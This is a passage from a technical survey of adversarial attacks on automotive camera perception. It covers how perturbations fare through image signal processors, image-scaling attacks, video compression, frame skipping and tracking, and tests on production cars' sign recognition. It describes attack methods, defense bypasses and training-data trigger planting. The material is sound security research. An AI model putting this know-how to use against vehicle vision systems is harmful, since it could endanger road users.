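Signals transferred between the two hardware ISPs in only about a third of cases, even though the classifier was the same. An attacker with an exact copy of a car's recognition model but the wrong ISP could lose most of the attack's effect. Counting only changed labels somewhat understates the disturbance. Signals made for the Myriad 2 changed the label on the Mali-C71 in 28.4% of images but shifted the classifier's confidence by more than 0.15 in 50.6%.

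The last two rows nearly isolate the effect of one processing step, a bilateral filter that denoises the image. Adding it cut the success rate of signals designed without it from 98.2% to 40.4%. But signals designed with the filter in mind succeeded 97.3% of the time with the filter in place, and nearly always without it. Denoising therefore offers much less protection against attackers who account for it.

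Adding the second term made the signals very selective. Those designed for the two hardware ISPs still succeeded on 92.2% and 93.8% of images, but errors on the hardware ISP they did not target fell below 5%, and errors on the software ISPs fell to zero.

The paper's claim of physical success above 90% rests on these figures, but the test was only partly physical. The scenes were photographs of a monitor and two of the ISPs were real hardware, but the perturbation was added to the data after the sensor and never passed through a lens. Kühr and colleagues list the physical world as this attack's entry point, with a range of less than 1 m, and rate its risk as medium. That description doesn't fit the ISP test, in which the attacker needs access to the raw data.

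It does fit a second experiment, in which Phan and colleagues added the perturbation to the image on the monitor. They compared a commercial lens with a simple three-element plastic one, using the same Mali-C71 image signal processor with both. The perturbations fooled the classifier about 90% of the time with the lens they were designed for and less than 10% of the time with the other.

Phan and colleagues give another comparison on their project page that may be the most useful result for judging other studies. With the same limit on the perturbation's strength, 0.1% of the displayed attacks worked when they optimized against the classifier alone, and up to 95% worked when they also included the lens, sensor and ISP in the optimization. In terms of the formula from the first section, the first attack used g and the second used Jᵀg.

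Even the lens experiment differed greatly from road conditions. The monitor was stationary and directly in front of the camera, and each perturbation covered a whole picture and was made for that picture alone. The classifier's task was to identify everyday objects, not to find signs. Differences between cameras probably also matter less for a bold printed patch, because every ISP has to preserve large, high-contrast shapes to produce a usable picture. They should matter most for faint or finely detailed signals.

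### Image-scaling attacks

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the image-scaling attack, which hides one picture inside a larger one. The hidden picture appears when software shrinks the larger one.

When a program uses nearest-neighbor scaling to shrink a 1,280 by 720 image by a factor of four in each direction, it keeps one pixel from each block of 16. The result therefore depends on only 57,600 of the 921,600 pixels, or 6.25%. An attacker can write a picture of a stop sign into those pixels and leave a photograph of an empty road in the rest. At full size the road looks slightly speckled, but the model receives only the stop sign. Area averaging gives all 16 pixels equal weight, so if each has a value of 100, raising one to 200 raises the result to only about 106. With nearest-neighbor scaling, the result would rise to 200 if that pixel were the one kept.

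Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to pixels that have too much influence on the resized image. Basic bilinear scaling, the default in several machine-learning tools, blends at most two neighboring pixels in each direction. When it shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height, it uses at most a quarter of the pixels. The attacker has to know the scaling method and the final size but nothing about the model. Even a perfectly robust model would be fooled, because the resized image really does show a stop sign.

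In *Adversarial RAW*, Li and Chen (2022) applied the attack to raw data, which is harder because demosaicing spreads each raw value over neighboring pixels and later steps change it again. Like Phan and colleagues, they trained a network to imitate the ISP and optimized the raw data through it. After OpenISP, a software ISP, processed the images and they were shrunk, a classifier labeled every one as the hidden picture. This 100% success rate counts only the wrong labels. With bicubic scaling, which blends more pixels, the changes to the raw data for one of the five hidden pictures clearly exceeded Li and Chen's own limit. Simple filters that replace each raw value with the average or median of its surroundings reduced the success rate to zero, but the attack files were not designed to withstand these filters.

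The attacker in this scenario writes values into individual raw pixels. Someone outside the car can't do that, because the lens spreads light over neighboring pixels and the alignment between a printed pattern and the pixel grid changes constantly. In the example camera from earlier, a 0.75 m sign 10 m away is 103 pixels wide. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, it is 108 pixels wide in the next frame. Dots on the sign that matched every fourth pixel in the first frame would slip by more than four pixels across the sign's width in the second. An outside attacker could perhaps produce moiré or false colors this way, but producing a chosen hidden picture would take access to the camera's data or to the software that handles them.

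Attackers can also exploit image scaling indirectly, through training data. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) point out in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that a scaling attack can hide a trigger in training images. The trigger appears only when the training software shrinks the images, so a person checking the originals would miss it. The attacker could later place the same trigger on a real object, which doesn't require pixel-level precision.

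Area averaging is the obvious remedy and takes little computation. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) calls these attacks easy to detect and defeat, and notes that only some common tools are vulnerable by default. Quiring, Müller and Rieck could reliably detect attacks that replace the whole downscaled image, even when the attacker knew about the detector.

That optimism holds for attacks that hide a complete picture. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) instead used the favored pixels to hide an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which is much smaller than a complete picture. Their attacker could send images to the system and see only the resulting labels, but still gained an advantage from the scaling step under four of five published defenses, including median filtering and all three detectors they tested. The exception was a filter that replaces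 pixels with randomly chosen neighbors.

### The ISP as a defense

Since changing the ISP can ruin a faint signal, a car might deliberately use its ISP as a filter. Kühr and colleagues suggest that running raw data through different ISPs could weaken many kinds of adversarial pattern, including printed ones. They cite *All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021), which supports only part of this claim.

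In their defense, a neural network takes a finished image, which may contain an attack, and estimates the raw data that could have produced it. Two ISPs, one learned and one conventional, each turn this data back into an image. The software then blends the two images, giving the learned ISP's output 70% of the weight. The conventional ISP has no usable gradient, which is meant to hinder attackers who know about the defense.

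Against one standard attack with small perturbations, a classifier with this defense labeled 66% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 50% for the best competing method. Most of the benefit seems to come from converting images to raw data and back, and little from using two ISPs. Under a simpler attack, the conventional ISP alone reached 64.3% accuracy, the learned one 65.4% and the blend 66.0%. The quality of the raw training data mattered far more. When the networks learned from artificial raw images without real sensor noise, accuracy under the first attack dropped from 66% to 47%.

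Attackers who know about the defense can adapt, and one established method is to substitute an approximation for any step that has no usable gradient. Zhang and colleagues had to modify their defense slightly to test it against this method, and accuracy fell to 39%. The competing defenses did much worse, at 6% or less. But the same type of classifier gets about 76% of unaltered pictures right, so the adapted attack still eliminated nearly half of the correct answers. All these attacks were faint digital perturbations. A printed patch consists of strong, coarse shapes, which both ISPs are built to reproduce, so there is little reason to expect the same protection against it.

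Randomizing ISP settings is an attractive alternative because it removes the fixed target. If a scaler picks a random pixel from each block of 16, a planted pixel gets through only one time in 16. Randomization works best against an attacker who must learn about the system by sending it images. An attacker with full knowledge of the system can use expectation over transformation, treating the random settings as one more varying condition, like distance or brightness. Gao and colleagues say that this easily defeats randomized filters in the white-box case. The attack is still possible, but it has to work under every likely setting, which should force it to be bolder and easier to see.

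Random settings can also make the car's own recognition less accurate. Phan and colleagues had to retrain their classifier on pictures from their ISPs because the differences in color would otherwise have affected its accuracy. A car that varied its settings would need similar training across the whole range, and that range would have to be narrow enough to keep detection reliable on ordinary roads.

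Delay is a harder limit for learned ISPs. The Mali-C71 can process 12-megapixel images at up to 100 a second using less than one watt. In *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025), a learned method called RAW-Adapter took 158 ms to process a raw image of about 8 megapixels. A camera running at 30 frames a second captures nearly five frames in that time. Detection improved over a default ISP by at most 0.4 points on one collection of photographs and 3.7 points on another of low-light scenes.

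Much of the current interest in raw images concerns low light. *ILLRAW* (2026) describes two established approaches, tuning a conventional ISP for the detector and training a neural ISP jointly with the detector, and proposes a detector that works on raw images directly. These methods aim at accurate detection, and they could either strengthen or weaken security. A detector that reads raw data avoids the false colors and lost detail that an ISP can introduce. But a neural ISP has a gradient, which makes joint training possible, and an attacker who obtains a copy can use that gradient directly, whereas Phan and colleagues first had to build an imitation of the closed ISP. If many car models adopted the same neural ISP, there would also be fewer of the differences between cameras that currently limit the transfer of attacks.

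## Video compression

An encoder usually compresses the finished picture before it is recorded or sent over a network. Dashcam files, most network cameras and remote-driving links use compressed video, typically in H.264 or its successor H.265, but openpilot's live driving model receives its frames before compression. Encoders save space by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to miss, and a faint adversarial perturbation often consists of such detail.

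### Prediction, transform and rounding

JPEG, the common format for photographs, is simpler than video compression. The encoder separates brightness from color and usually stores the color at lower resolution. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 values and applies a transform that describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat area to fine stripes and checks. A number called a coefficient gives the strength of each pattern. The encoder then quantizes each coefficient by dividing it by a step size and rounding the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies by the step size, but it can't restore what the rounding removed. The steps are normally larger for fine patterns, which people see less well.

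H.264 and H.265 add prediction. The encoder predicts each block from neighboring pixels in the same frame or from a shifted piece of another frame that it has already coded. It then transforms and quantizes only the difference between the block and its prediction. H.264 uses transform blocks of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 values, while H.265 allows up to 32 by 32.

Schäfer, Wiegand and Schwarz (2003), in *The emerging H.264/AVC standard*, describe H.264 as coding video in 4:2:0, the format with reduced color resolution that openpilot's frames also use. In this format, a pattern of alternating red and green columns, each one pixel wide and equally bright, would disappear before any rounding, because every red pixel shares its color values with a green one and both turn the same muddy yellow.

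In H.264, a setting called the quantization parameter, or QP, controls the step size. It runs from 0 to 51. Richardson (2003), in *H.264 / MPEG-4 Part 10*, gives the basic operation as plain rounding:

stored value = round(coefficient / step), where step ≈ 0.625 × 2^(QP/6)

The step doubles whenever QP rises by 6. Fora Soft, a video software company, gives the same doubling rule for H.265.

At QP 30, the quantization step is 20. If a faint signal adds 6 to a coefficient that would otherwise be zero, 6/20 rounds to zero and the signal is lost. A patch that adds 60 is stored as 3, and the decoder restores the full 60. The table shows the same two signals at other settings.

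| QP | Step | Faint signal of 6 becomes | Patch signal of 60 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| 24 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| 42 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 48 | 160 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding can also make a change larger. At QP 30, a coefficient of 29 becomes 20, but one of 35 becomes 40, so a change of 6 grows to 20. This happens only when a coefficient lies close to a rounding boundary. An attacker who edits a digital file can look for such coefficients, but one who puts a sticker on a sign can't know where the boundaries will be.

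Whether a perturbation survives compression depends on its pattern as well as its strength. Suppose it changes every pixel in a 4 by 4 block by 6 brightness levels out of 255. If it brightens every pixel, the whole change goes into one coefficient, which rises by 24 and rounds to 20. If it brightens some pixels and darkens others so irregularly that the change spreads evenly over all 16 coefficients, each changes by only 6 and rounds to zero. Optimized digital perturbations usually look like noise, so compression tends to remove them, while the more uniform change from a broad sticker is more likely to survive.

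The encoder also changes QP during a recording to keep to a target bitrate, raising it when the scene is busy and lowering it when little changes. An increase of 12 makes the quantization step four times larger, so a patch that keeps its detail on an empty road could lose much of it in traffic. The name of the codec is also a poor guide to quality. Wiegand and Sullivan note in *Overview of the H.264 / AVC Video Coding Standard* that the standard allows even crude encoders and doesn't guarantee how good the decoded picture will look. Two dashcams that both record in H.265 may therefore compress the same sign quite differently.

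### How an altered block reaches later frames

A video encoder codes some frames, called I-frames, independently of other frames. It predicts the P-frames between them from earlier frames, and for B-frames it can use later frames as well. An altered block in one frame can therefore be used to predict part of the next frame.

If a brief flash of light raises the coefficient of 29 from the earlier example to 35 during an I-frame, the encoder stores 40. In the next frame the flash is over and the true value is 29 again, so the difference from the prediction is −11. Plain rounding turns this into −20 and brings the value back to 20. But zeros take up very little space, so many encoders round differences like this one to zero, which leaves the block at 40. The error can last until the scene changes enough for the encoder to send a correction, or until the next I-frame, which could take up to a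 second if there is one I-frame a second. Motion can also carry the error elsewhere, because the encoder may use a shifted copy of the altered block to predict a different part of the picture.

Strong errors don't last this way. If a flash adds 60 to a pixel's value in one frame, the next frame differs from its prediction by 60, and the encoder corrects the difference.

Prediction doesn't help preserve a faint printed pattern either. If the I-frame loses the pattern, the next frame again differs from its prediction by only 6, and the encoder drops the difference again. Fine print on an approaching sign is even harder to preserve because the sign grows between frames, from 103 to 108 pixels wide in one frame in the previous section's example. H.264 and H.265 predict from shifted copies, not enlarged ones, so the copy doesn't quite fit and the encoder has to correct the detail in every frame.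 At a low bitrate, it drops many of those corrections.

### Faint perturbations and learned codecs

Tests on video mostly agree with this arithmetic. *RoVISQ* (Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2023) found that compression could remove the best existing perturbations against video classifiers. The designers of those perturbations had left compression out of their threat models. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) had similarly found that perturbations added to pixel values might stop working after compression, while slight warping of the frame still worked well. Warping moves large, visible edges, which an encoder has to preserve.

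Some attacks survive heavy compression. *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020) attacked two programs that detect faked videos, and the attack still succeeded in 80% and 91% of cases after H.264 compression at a quantization setting of 40, where the step is over 60. These detectors only have to choose between real and fake, and they probably rely on subtle traces that compression also damages, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on road-sign recognition.

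Chang and colleagues went on to build perturbations that survive compression. Their targets were learned codecs, in which neural networks do the prediction and coding. Such a codec has gradients, so an attacker can optimize through it as through any other network. A codec normally balances the number of bits R against the distortion D of the decoded picture. The attacker turns this around and looks for a small perturbation that increases

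Σ (R + λD)

over a group of frames, where λ sets the relative weight of the two. Another term in the optimization makes a classifier misread the decoded video.

The perturbations lowered picture quality by up to 5.6 decibels (about 3.6 times as much squared error) and raised the bitrate by up to 2.4 times. They also fooled a classifier of human activities in over 90% of cases. Chang and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the video data before it reaches the encoder, for example with malware. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a review of learned codecs, lists several newer attacks, including some that plant hidden triggers in a codec's training data. But dashcams use H.264 and H.265, which are not neural networks, and none of these results show that the same perturbations would work on them.

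### NetFlick

A related attack, *NetFlick* (Chang, Sheybani and colleagues, 2023), needs no access to the data. It uses a color-changing smart bulb to make the light in a room flicker. The flicker changes the color of the whole frame by the same amount, so the attacker chooses only three values per frame, one for each color channel.

This is enough to disrupt a codec that relies on successive frames being similar. In a still scene, almost every block matches its prediction. If the light then brightens the frame by 10 levels, the flat-pattern coefficient of every 4 by 4 block is off by 40, and the encoder has to use bits on the entire picture.

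In the physical test, the picture quality of a learned codec fell by up to 6.5 decibels and its bitrate rose by up to 1.6 times. The paper also reports success rates of 83% to 98% against classifiers, but these come from digital tests on videos of hand gestures. In digital tests of the codec, random flicker alone lowered quality by about 10 decibels on average. The physical test did not include a comparison with random flicker, so it doesn't show how much the optimized pattern added to the effect of ordinary flicker.

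H.264 and H.265 can correct for a uniform change in brightness using weighted prediction, though an inexpensive encoder may not use it. Without that correction, an encoder with a fixed bitrate would have to raise its quantization parameter (QP), blurring the whole image, including real signs. Nobody seems to have tested this on a road. One lamp there also lights much less of the scene than a bulb does in a room.

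### Patches and natural-looking changes

The evidence on patches comes from JPEG rather than video codecs. In *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested patches that hide people from the detector YOLOv3. With an established patch design, the detector missed 91.2% of people, but only 83.6% when the patch was JPEG-compressed. Most of this drop came from people who appeared small in the picture. For those less than 30% as tall as the picture, the miss rate fell from 83.0% to 71.1%, while for those who appeared large it fell from 97.0% to 93.0%.

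Lei and colleagues' own patch relies more on coarse patterns, and they report a smaller drop, from 93.7% to 88.0%. This comparison is doubtful because all four JPEG figures for the patch match, to within 0.01 points, the paper's results elsewhere for a different version tested without JPEG. One set may be in the wrong table.

Lei and colleagues also compressed only the patch file, at 950 by 950 pixels, then shrank it and pasted it into photographs. In a car, the patch is already small in the frame when the encoder receives it. A detail that filled several blocks in their file might share a single block with the edge of the sign, so compression probably affects a distant patch more than it did in their test.

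A 2026 study applied JPEG to whole driving pictures. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, attacked software that draws a map of lane dividers and road boundaries from a car's six cameras. Their system, MIRAGE, searches for changes that look natural, such as shadows or a wet road surface:

1. It converts a real driving scene into the internal code of an image generator trained on driving pictures.
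2. It changes this code slightly and has the generator redraw the scene, with the true road layout as a fixed condition.
3. It runs the mapping software on the new pictures and calculates which further changes to the code would cause larger errors. Another term in the optimization favors pictures that match a description such as "a wet road surface".

The table compares MIRAGE with a faint pixel perturbation and a roadside patch, each meant to hide road boundaries. It gives the number of boundaries the software found under each attack, without a defense and with each of three defenses. The software found an average of 8.14 boundaries in the original pictures of 100 scenes.

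| Attack | No defense | JPEG | Median filter | Cleaning with an image generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| Roadside patch | 6.58 | 7.61 | 7.93 | 7.89 |
| MIRAGE | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |

JPEG compression restored 54% of the boundaries lost to the pixel perturbation and 66% of the few lost to the patch, but only 19% of those lost to MIRAGE. The median filter, which smooths the picture, worked better than JPEG against all three attacks. MIRAGE also made the software report an average of 1.88 nonexistent boundaries per scene, of which 1.75 remained after JPEG, while the other two attacks added none.

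This is consistent with how encoders round values, since a shadow consists of large, smooth changes that an encoder has to keep for the picture to look right. It is less clear how an attacker could use this, because MIRAGE redraws all the camera pictures at once and nobody can repaint a street to match. However, Wang and colleagues copied the main outlines of some patterns onto a closed road in chalk, and the mapping software then made errors of the intended kind. Two AI models that judged the pictures rated 80% and 84% of MIRAGE's as realistic, compared with at least 96% of the originals.

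### When the signal comes after compression

All of this assumes that the encoder receives the signal along with the rest of the picture. The result changes if the attacker adds the signal after compression. With C for compression, x for the picture, δ for a signal added before it and η for one added after it, the model receives one of two inputs:

C(x + δ) or C(x) + η

Rounding can remove δ, but it never touches η.

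Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, argue that compression even helps the second kind of attacker. A classifier gives the right answer as long as the correct label scores higher than every other label. Compression removes some of the detail that gives the correct label its higher score, so a smaller change to the image is enough to change the answer. They tested many small variations of each of 100 pictures and found that the share keeping the correct label shrank as JPEG quality fell.

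The paper's main example uses CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories, and a classifier with 79.3% accuracy. According to the text, a simple one-step attack cut accuracy to 23.4% when applied to the original pictures and to 8.5% when applied after JPEG. But the results table lists 10.0% for the attack on the original pictures, a difference of only 1.6 points. In another table, the attack after JPEG was stronger at all four strengths tested, by 3.9 points at the lowest and 0.7 at the highest, although the text describes a gap that grows with strength. With a stronger, repeated attack, the order in the main results table is reversed, with accuracy at 0.01% without JPEG and 4.7% after it.

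The results for six classifiers trained to resist attacks are more consistent. At the same strength, the one-step attack left accuracy about 7 to 9 points lower when it came after JPEG compression. The compression itself may have caused part of that loss. On a larger collection of photographs, JPEG alone cut one classifier's accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7%.

The result was clearer in the reverse order, when Evans and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-100 pictures and then compressed them. Accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.9% because JPEG removed enough of the perturbation to restore many correct answers, though far from all.

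The finding comes from still-image classifiers, not detectors on driving video. It applies to an attacker who can alter the decoded pictures before they reach the model. A sticker or a lamp acts before the encoder, so the finding doesn't mean that a dashcam's compression makes stickers more dangerous.

### Compression as a defense

Since compression removes many faint perturbations, a system could compress its pictures as a defense. Rounding also hinders attackers who rely on gradients, because a tiny change to a coefficient usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. *Keep It Real* (2025) recounts that Guo and colleagues presented JPEG as a very effective defense, and that Shin and Song then bypassed it entirely by replacing JPEG with a version that has usable gradients.

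A video encoder is harder to imitate. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) notes that no compact formula with usable gradients reproduces a video codec, whose distortion depends on the picture, the encoder's settings and the grouping of frames. The paper studies hidden marks, which must survive compression just as an adversarial signal must, and it leaves open whether a mark that withstands JPEG will withstand a video codec. An attacker doesn't need a formula, however, because H.264 and H.265 encoders are freely available. A program can encode many candidate patterns, run a detector on the decoded video and keep the patterns that work best. It can also average each pattern's results over several QP values, since the real one is unknown.

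The designs of standard codecs are public, so a defense can't depend on keeping them secret. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) criticizes an earlier defense because its designers tested it only against attackers who didn't know about it. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) describes the same pattern in attacks on training data. Earlier invisible triggers fail after lossy compression, but triggers designed for compression still work, even after a second round of JPEG. This matters for companies such as comma, which train new models on road video from customers' cars.

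Some learned codecs may hold up better. In *Keep It Real*, codecs whose decoders fill in realistic detail lost only a little accuracy under attacks designed for them. In a car, however, the detail a decoder fills in on a small, blurred sign could look realistic but be wrong.

A defender can compress video more heavily to counter visible patches, but this also makes real objects harder to detect. O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022) measured this effect without attacks in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*. They encoded 50 surveillance videos, including some dashcam footage, with H.264 at five quality settings on a scale similar to QP, and ran the YOLOv5 detector on the results. The F1 score, which combines missed objects and false detections, is 1 for a perfect detector.

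| Quality setting | Approximate step | Average bitrate (megabits per second) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 8 | 2.32 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 37 | 45 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 42 | 80 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 47 | 143 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The detector's score barely fell up to a setting of 37, although the step there was more than twice the one that erased the faint signal in the earlier example. Compression can therefore remove weak perturbations from attackers who haven't planned for it, with little harm to ordinary detection. The patch signal of 60 disappears only at a setting of about 47, where detection is clearly worse, and a black sticker on a white sign produces coefficients several times larger than 60. Detection fell most for small, fast-moving and poorly lit objects, and for bicycles, whose thin frames are easy to lose. Retraining the detector on compressed pictures improved its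 score by at most 1%.

Video compression also reduces object detection in remote driving. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) found that a detector recognized fewer objects in H.264 and H.265 video than in video that stores every frame as a separate JPEG. H.265 did worse than H.264, and bicycles became almost undetectable at low quality. However, H.265 can match the quality of H.264 at as little as half the bitrate, according to *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (2024). How well a detector works with H.265 therefore depends on whether engineers use that saving to lower the bitrate or to improve the image.

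### Testing detectors on saved dashcam files

Researchers often film a sign with a dashcam and run a detector on the saved file, so their results reflect both the camera and its encoder. If the car's own software reads uncompressed frames, the test may miss a danger because the encoder erased a pattern that could have worked on those frames. The test may also suggest a danger that doesn't exist, because compression alone can make a detector miss a small sign. Filming a clean sign at the same distance, speed and bitrate would reveal the second error but not the first.

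In Feldman and colleagues' recordings, detection confidence rose and fell with the flashing of emergency lights. They argue that flare is the main cause, and it may well be. But each flash also disrupts the encoder's predictions, and an encoder short of bits may then discard detail, so compression could produce dips in the same rhythm. Separating the two effects would require uncompressed frames from the same camera.

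When researchers digitally insert a patch into recorded video, the patch is sharper than the already compressed road around it unless they encode the edited clips again. This sharpness can make the patch more effective against a detector than a filmed patch would be, and also easier for a defense to find. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) used digital insertion to add moving patches to 100 clips from BDD100K, a public collection of driving videos.

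No published experiment seems to have filmed adversarial patches from a moving car and then varied the codec and bitrate to see when the patches stop working. The nearest studies either compress driving or surveillance video without attacks, or test attacks with JPEG or learned codecs. Researchers could fill this gap with an existing attack by saving uncompressed frames during a drive past a clean sign and a patched one, encoding copies with H.264 and H.265 at several bitrates, and running the same detector on every version. They would also need to report the interval between I-frames and the quantization parameter (QP) around the sign, because the clip's average bitrate doesn't show how coarsely the encoder quantized the sign.

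## Frame rate, tracking and memory

A car's software runs a recognition model on many frames and combines the results into one decision, such as whether to show the driver a stop sign. An adversarial pattern may therefore fool the model in most frames without affecting the car, or affect the car by fooling the model in only a few.

### Camera frames and processed frames

A camera's frame rate is the number of pictures it takes each second, but the model may process fewer. If the camera delivers 30 frames a second and the model needs 90 ms for each, the software can process only about every third frame and has to drop the others. Engineers may also skip frames deliberately, for example to share one processor among several cameras.

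An attack signal has no effect if it appears only in frames the model skips. But skipping can help an attacker, since light stripes that drift between frames and repeat their positions every third frame would always appear in the same place to a model that processes only every third frame.

A car travelling at 50 km/h takes 3.6 seconds to reach a sign that becomes readable at 50 m, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second captures 108 frames. Suppose a hiding attack makes the model miss the sign in 95% of frames, and that misses are independent between frames. The chance that the model misses the sign in all 108 frames is 0.95¹⁰⁸, or 0.4%. If the model processes only every third frame, the chance is 0.95³⁶, or about 16%.

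For an appearing attack, the same arithmetic favors the attacker. A false sign with a 5% chance of detection in each frame is detected at least once in 99.6% of passes, or in 84% if only every third frame is processed.

### Why neighboring frames are not independent

At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 46 cm between frames. A sign 40 m away looks about 1% larger in the second frame, while the light, the viewing angle and the sign's printed surface stay practically the same. A model usually gives the same answer for two nearly identical pictures, so its errors tend to last for several frames in a row.

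The table shows how much this matters. In the third row, every 12 consecutive frames (0.4 seconds) share one result. This run length is an assumption, and real runs vary.

| Frames | Independent results per pass | Real sign hidden throughout | False sign detected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 108 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Independent, every third processed | 36 | 16% | 84% |
| Groups of 12 with the same result | 9 | 63% | 37% |
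| All with the same result | 1 | 95% | 5% |

With groups of 12, processing every third frame makes no difference, because each group still contributes four frames with the same result. The simple calculation therefore overstates both how hard it is to hide a sign and how much skipping frames matters.

An attack's chance of success changes with distance. If a pattern works at 30 m but regularly fails at 8 m, the model will detect the sign at about the same point on every pass. A hiding attack can therefore fail even if its average success rate is high.

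### Voting and tracking

Software can require several frames to agree before it accepts a sign. If frames are independent, requiring three detections in a row cuts the false sign's chance of acceptance from 99.6% to about 1%. But the rule also makes real signs easier to hide. A real sign that the model detects in only 5% of frames has the same 1% chance of acceptance, so the hiding attack succeeds in about 99% of passes instead of 0.4%. The rule has much less effect if errors come in long runs, since a false detection that lasts 12 frames easily passes it.

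For vehicles and pedestrians, software usually goes further and tracks each object from frame to frame. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the common method:

1. For each object it already tracks, the software predicts a position in the next frame from the object's previous position and speed. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements.
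2. It matches these predictions with the detector's new boxes, usually by how much they overlap.
3. It corrects the position and speed of each matched object.
4. It starts a new track only after detecting an object for H frames, and deletes a track after R frames without a match.

One published recommendation is for a tracker to start a track once an object has been detected for 0.2 seconds (H) and delete it once the object has gone undetected for 2 seconds (R). At 30 frames a second, these are 6 and 60 frames, so an attack has to hide an object for 60 frames in a row to erase its existing track. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at 98% or more, which no attack they knew of had reached. If frames were independent, a 98% success rate per frame would give only about a 30% chance of hiding the object in all 60.

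That requirement applies only to objects with an existing track. A pattern that works from the moment an object comes into view only has to keep the detector from succeeding six times in a row, so it can fail occasionally. Tracking also can't make up for every weakness in the detector. For example, it did not smooth out the dips in confidence under flashing emergency lights.

### Three published attacks on four production cars

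Most attack studies test a recognition model without the software around it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested production cars instead. They used four of these five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which four they tested or which results belong to which car.

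Wang and colleagues selected the three hiding attacks that had already fooled unfamiliar models in physical tests. These were a version of Robust Physical Perturbations for object detectors (RP2) and two later attacks, SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. No code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. Their versions of RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the originals in the original setups, and their SIB did better, at 84.5% compared with 60.5%.

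Each attack was optimized once against YOLO v5 and once against Faster R-CNN, and the printed patterns were put on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car recognized both kinds of sign, one recognized only stop signs, and two recognized only speed-limit signs. With six patterns for each of these five pairs of car and sign, there were 30 combinations.

The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. For each combination, they drove toward the sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 m away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign.

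| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Overall | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The other 28 combinations had no effect in any run. The two successful ones hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, but that car still recognized speed-limit signs under every attack. One of RP2's patterns fooled a production car every time, although RP2 had the weakest transfer record. FTE failed on all four cars despite having the strongest record, which included a success against an unnamed production car in its original paper.

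The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% does not compare like with like, because the original figures were calculated per frame and the new one per whole approach. The sample of thirty combinations is also small. Even if they were all independent, a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 22% would fit the result.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their setup represents at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because they count the sales of all five brands, including one they didn't test, and assume that one model represents its whole brand.

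### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues looked for a reason why the attacks did so badly and found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its location, however long that takes. They call this spatial memorization and tested for it as follows:

1. With the car parked, they showed it a sign at the roadside for 1 or 3 seconds.
2. They hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds.
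3. They drove past the place where the sign had been and watched the dashboard.

In every trial, three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, whereas ordinary tracking usually keeps an undetected object for no more than 3 seconds. These three cars showed the speed limit after passing the spot where the sign had been, and the one that also recognized stop signs cleared the stop sign from its display at that spot. The fourth car did not keep the sign in memory in any trial.

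Spatial memorization makes hiding a sign harder, because one brief detection anywhere on the approach is enough for the car to store it. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be a major reason for the low success rate. Their results give only limited support for that explanation, because the car that was fooled does memorize signs, and the one that doesn't resisted all six stop-sign patterns. The patterns may instead have failed against most of the cars' models.

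The slow speed may also have contributed. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h, so the software had about six times as many frames in which to detect the sign. The same attacks might work better at normal speed. The tests also don't cover night or bad weather, and because the cars are anonymous, outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same models or check whether an update has changed the results. Map data cannot explain the failures, because no map contained these temporary signs.

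### Scoring a whole approach

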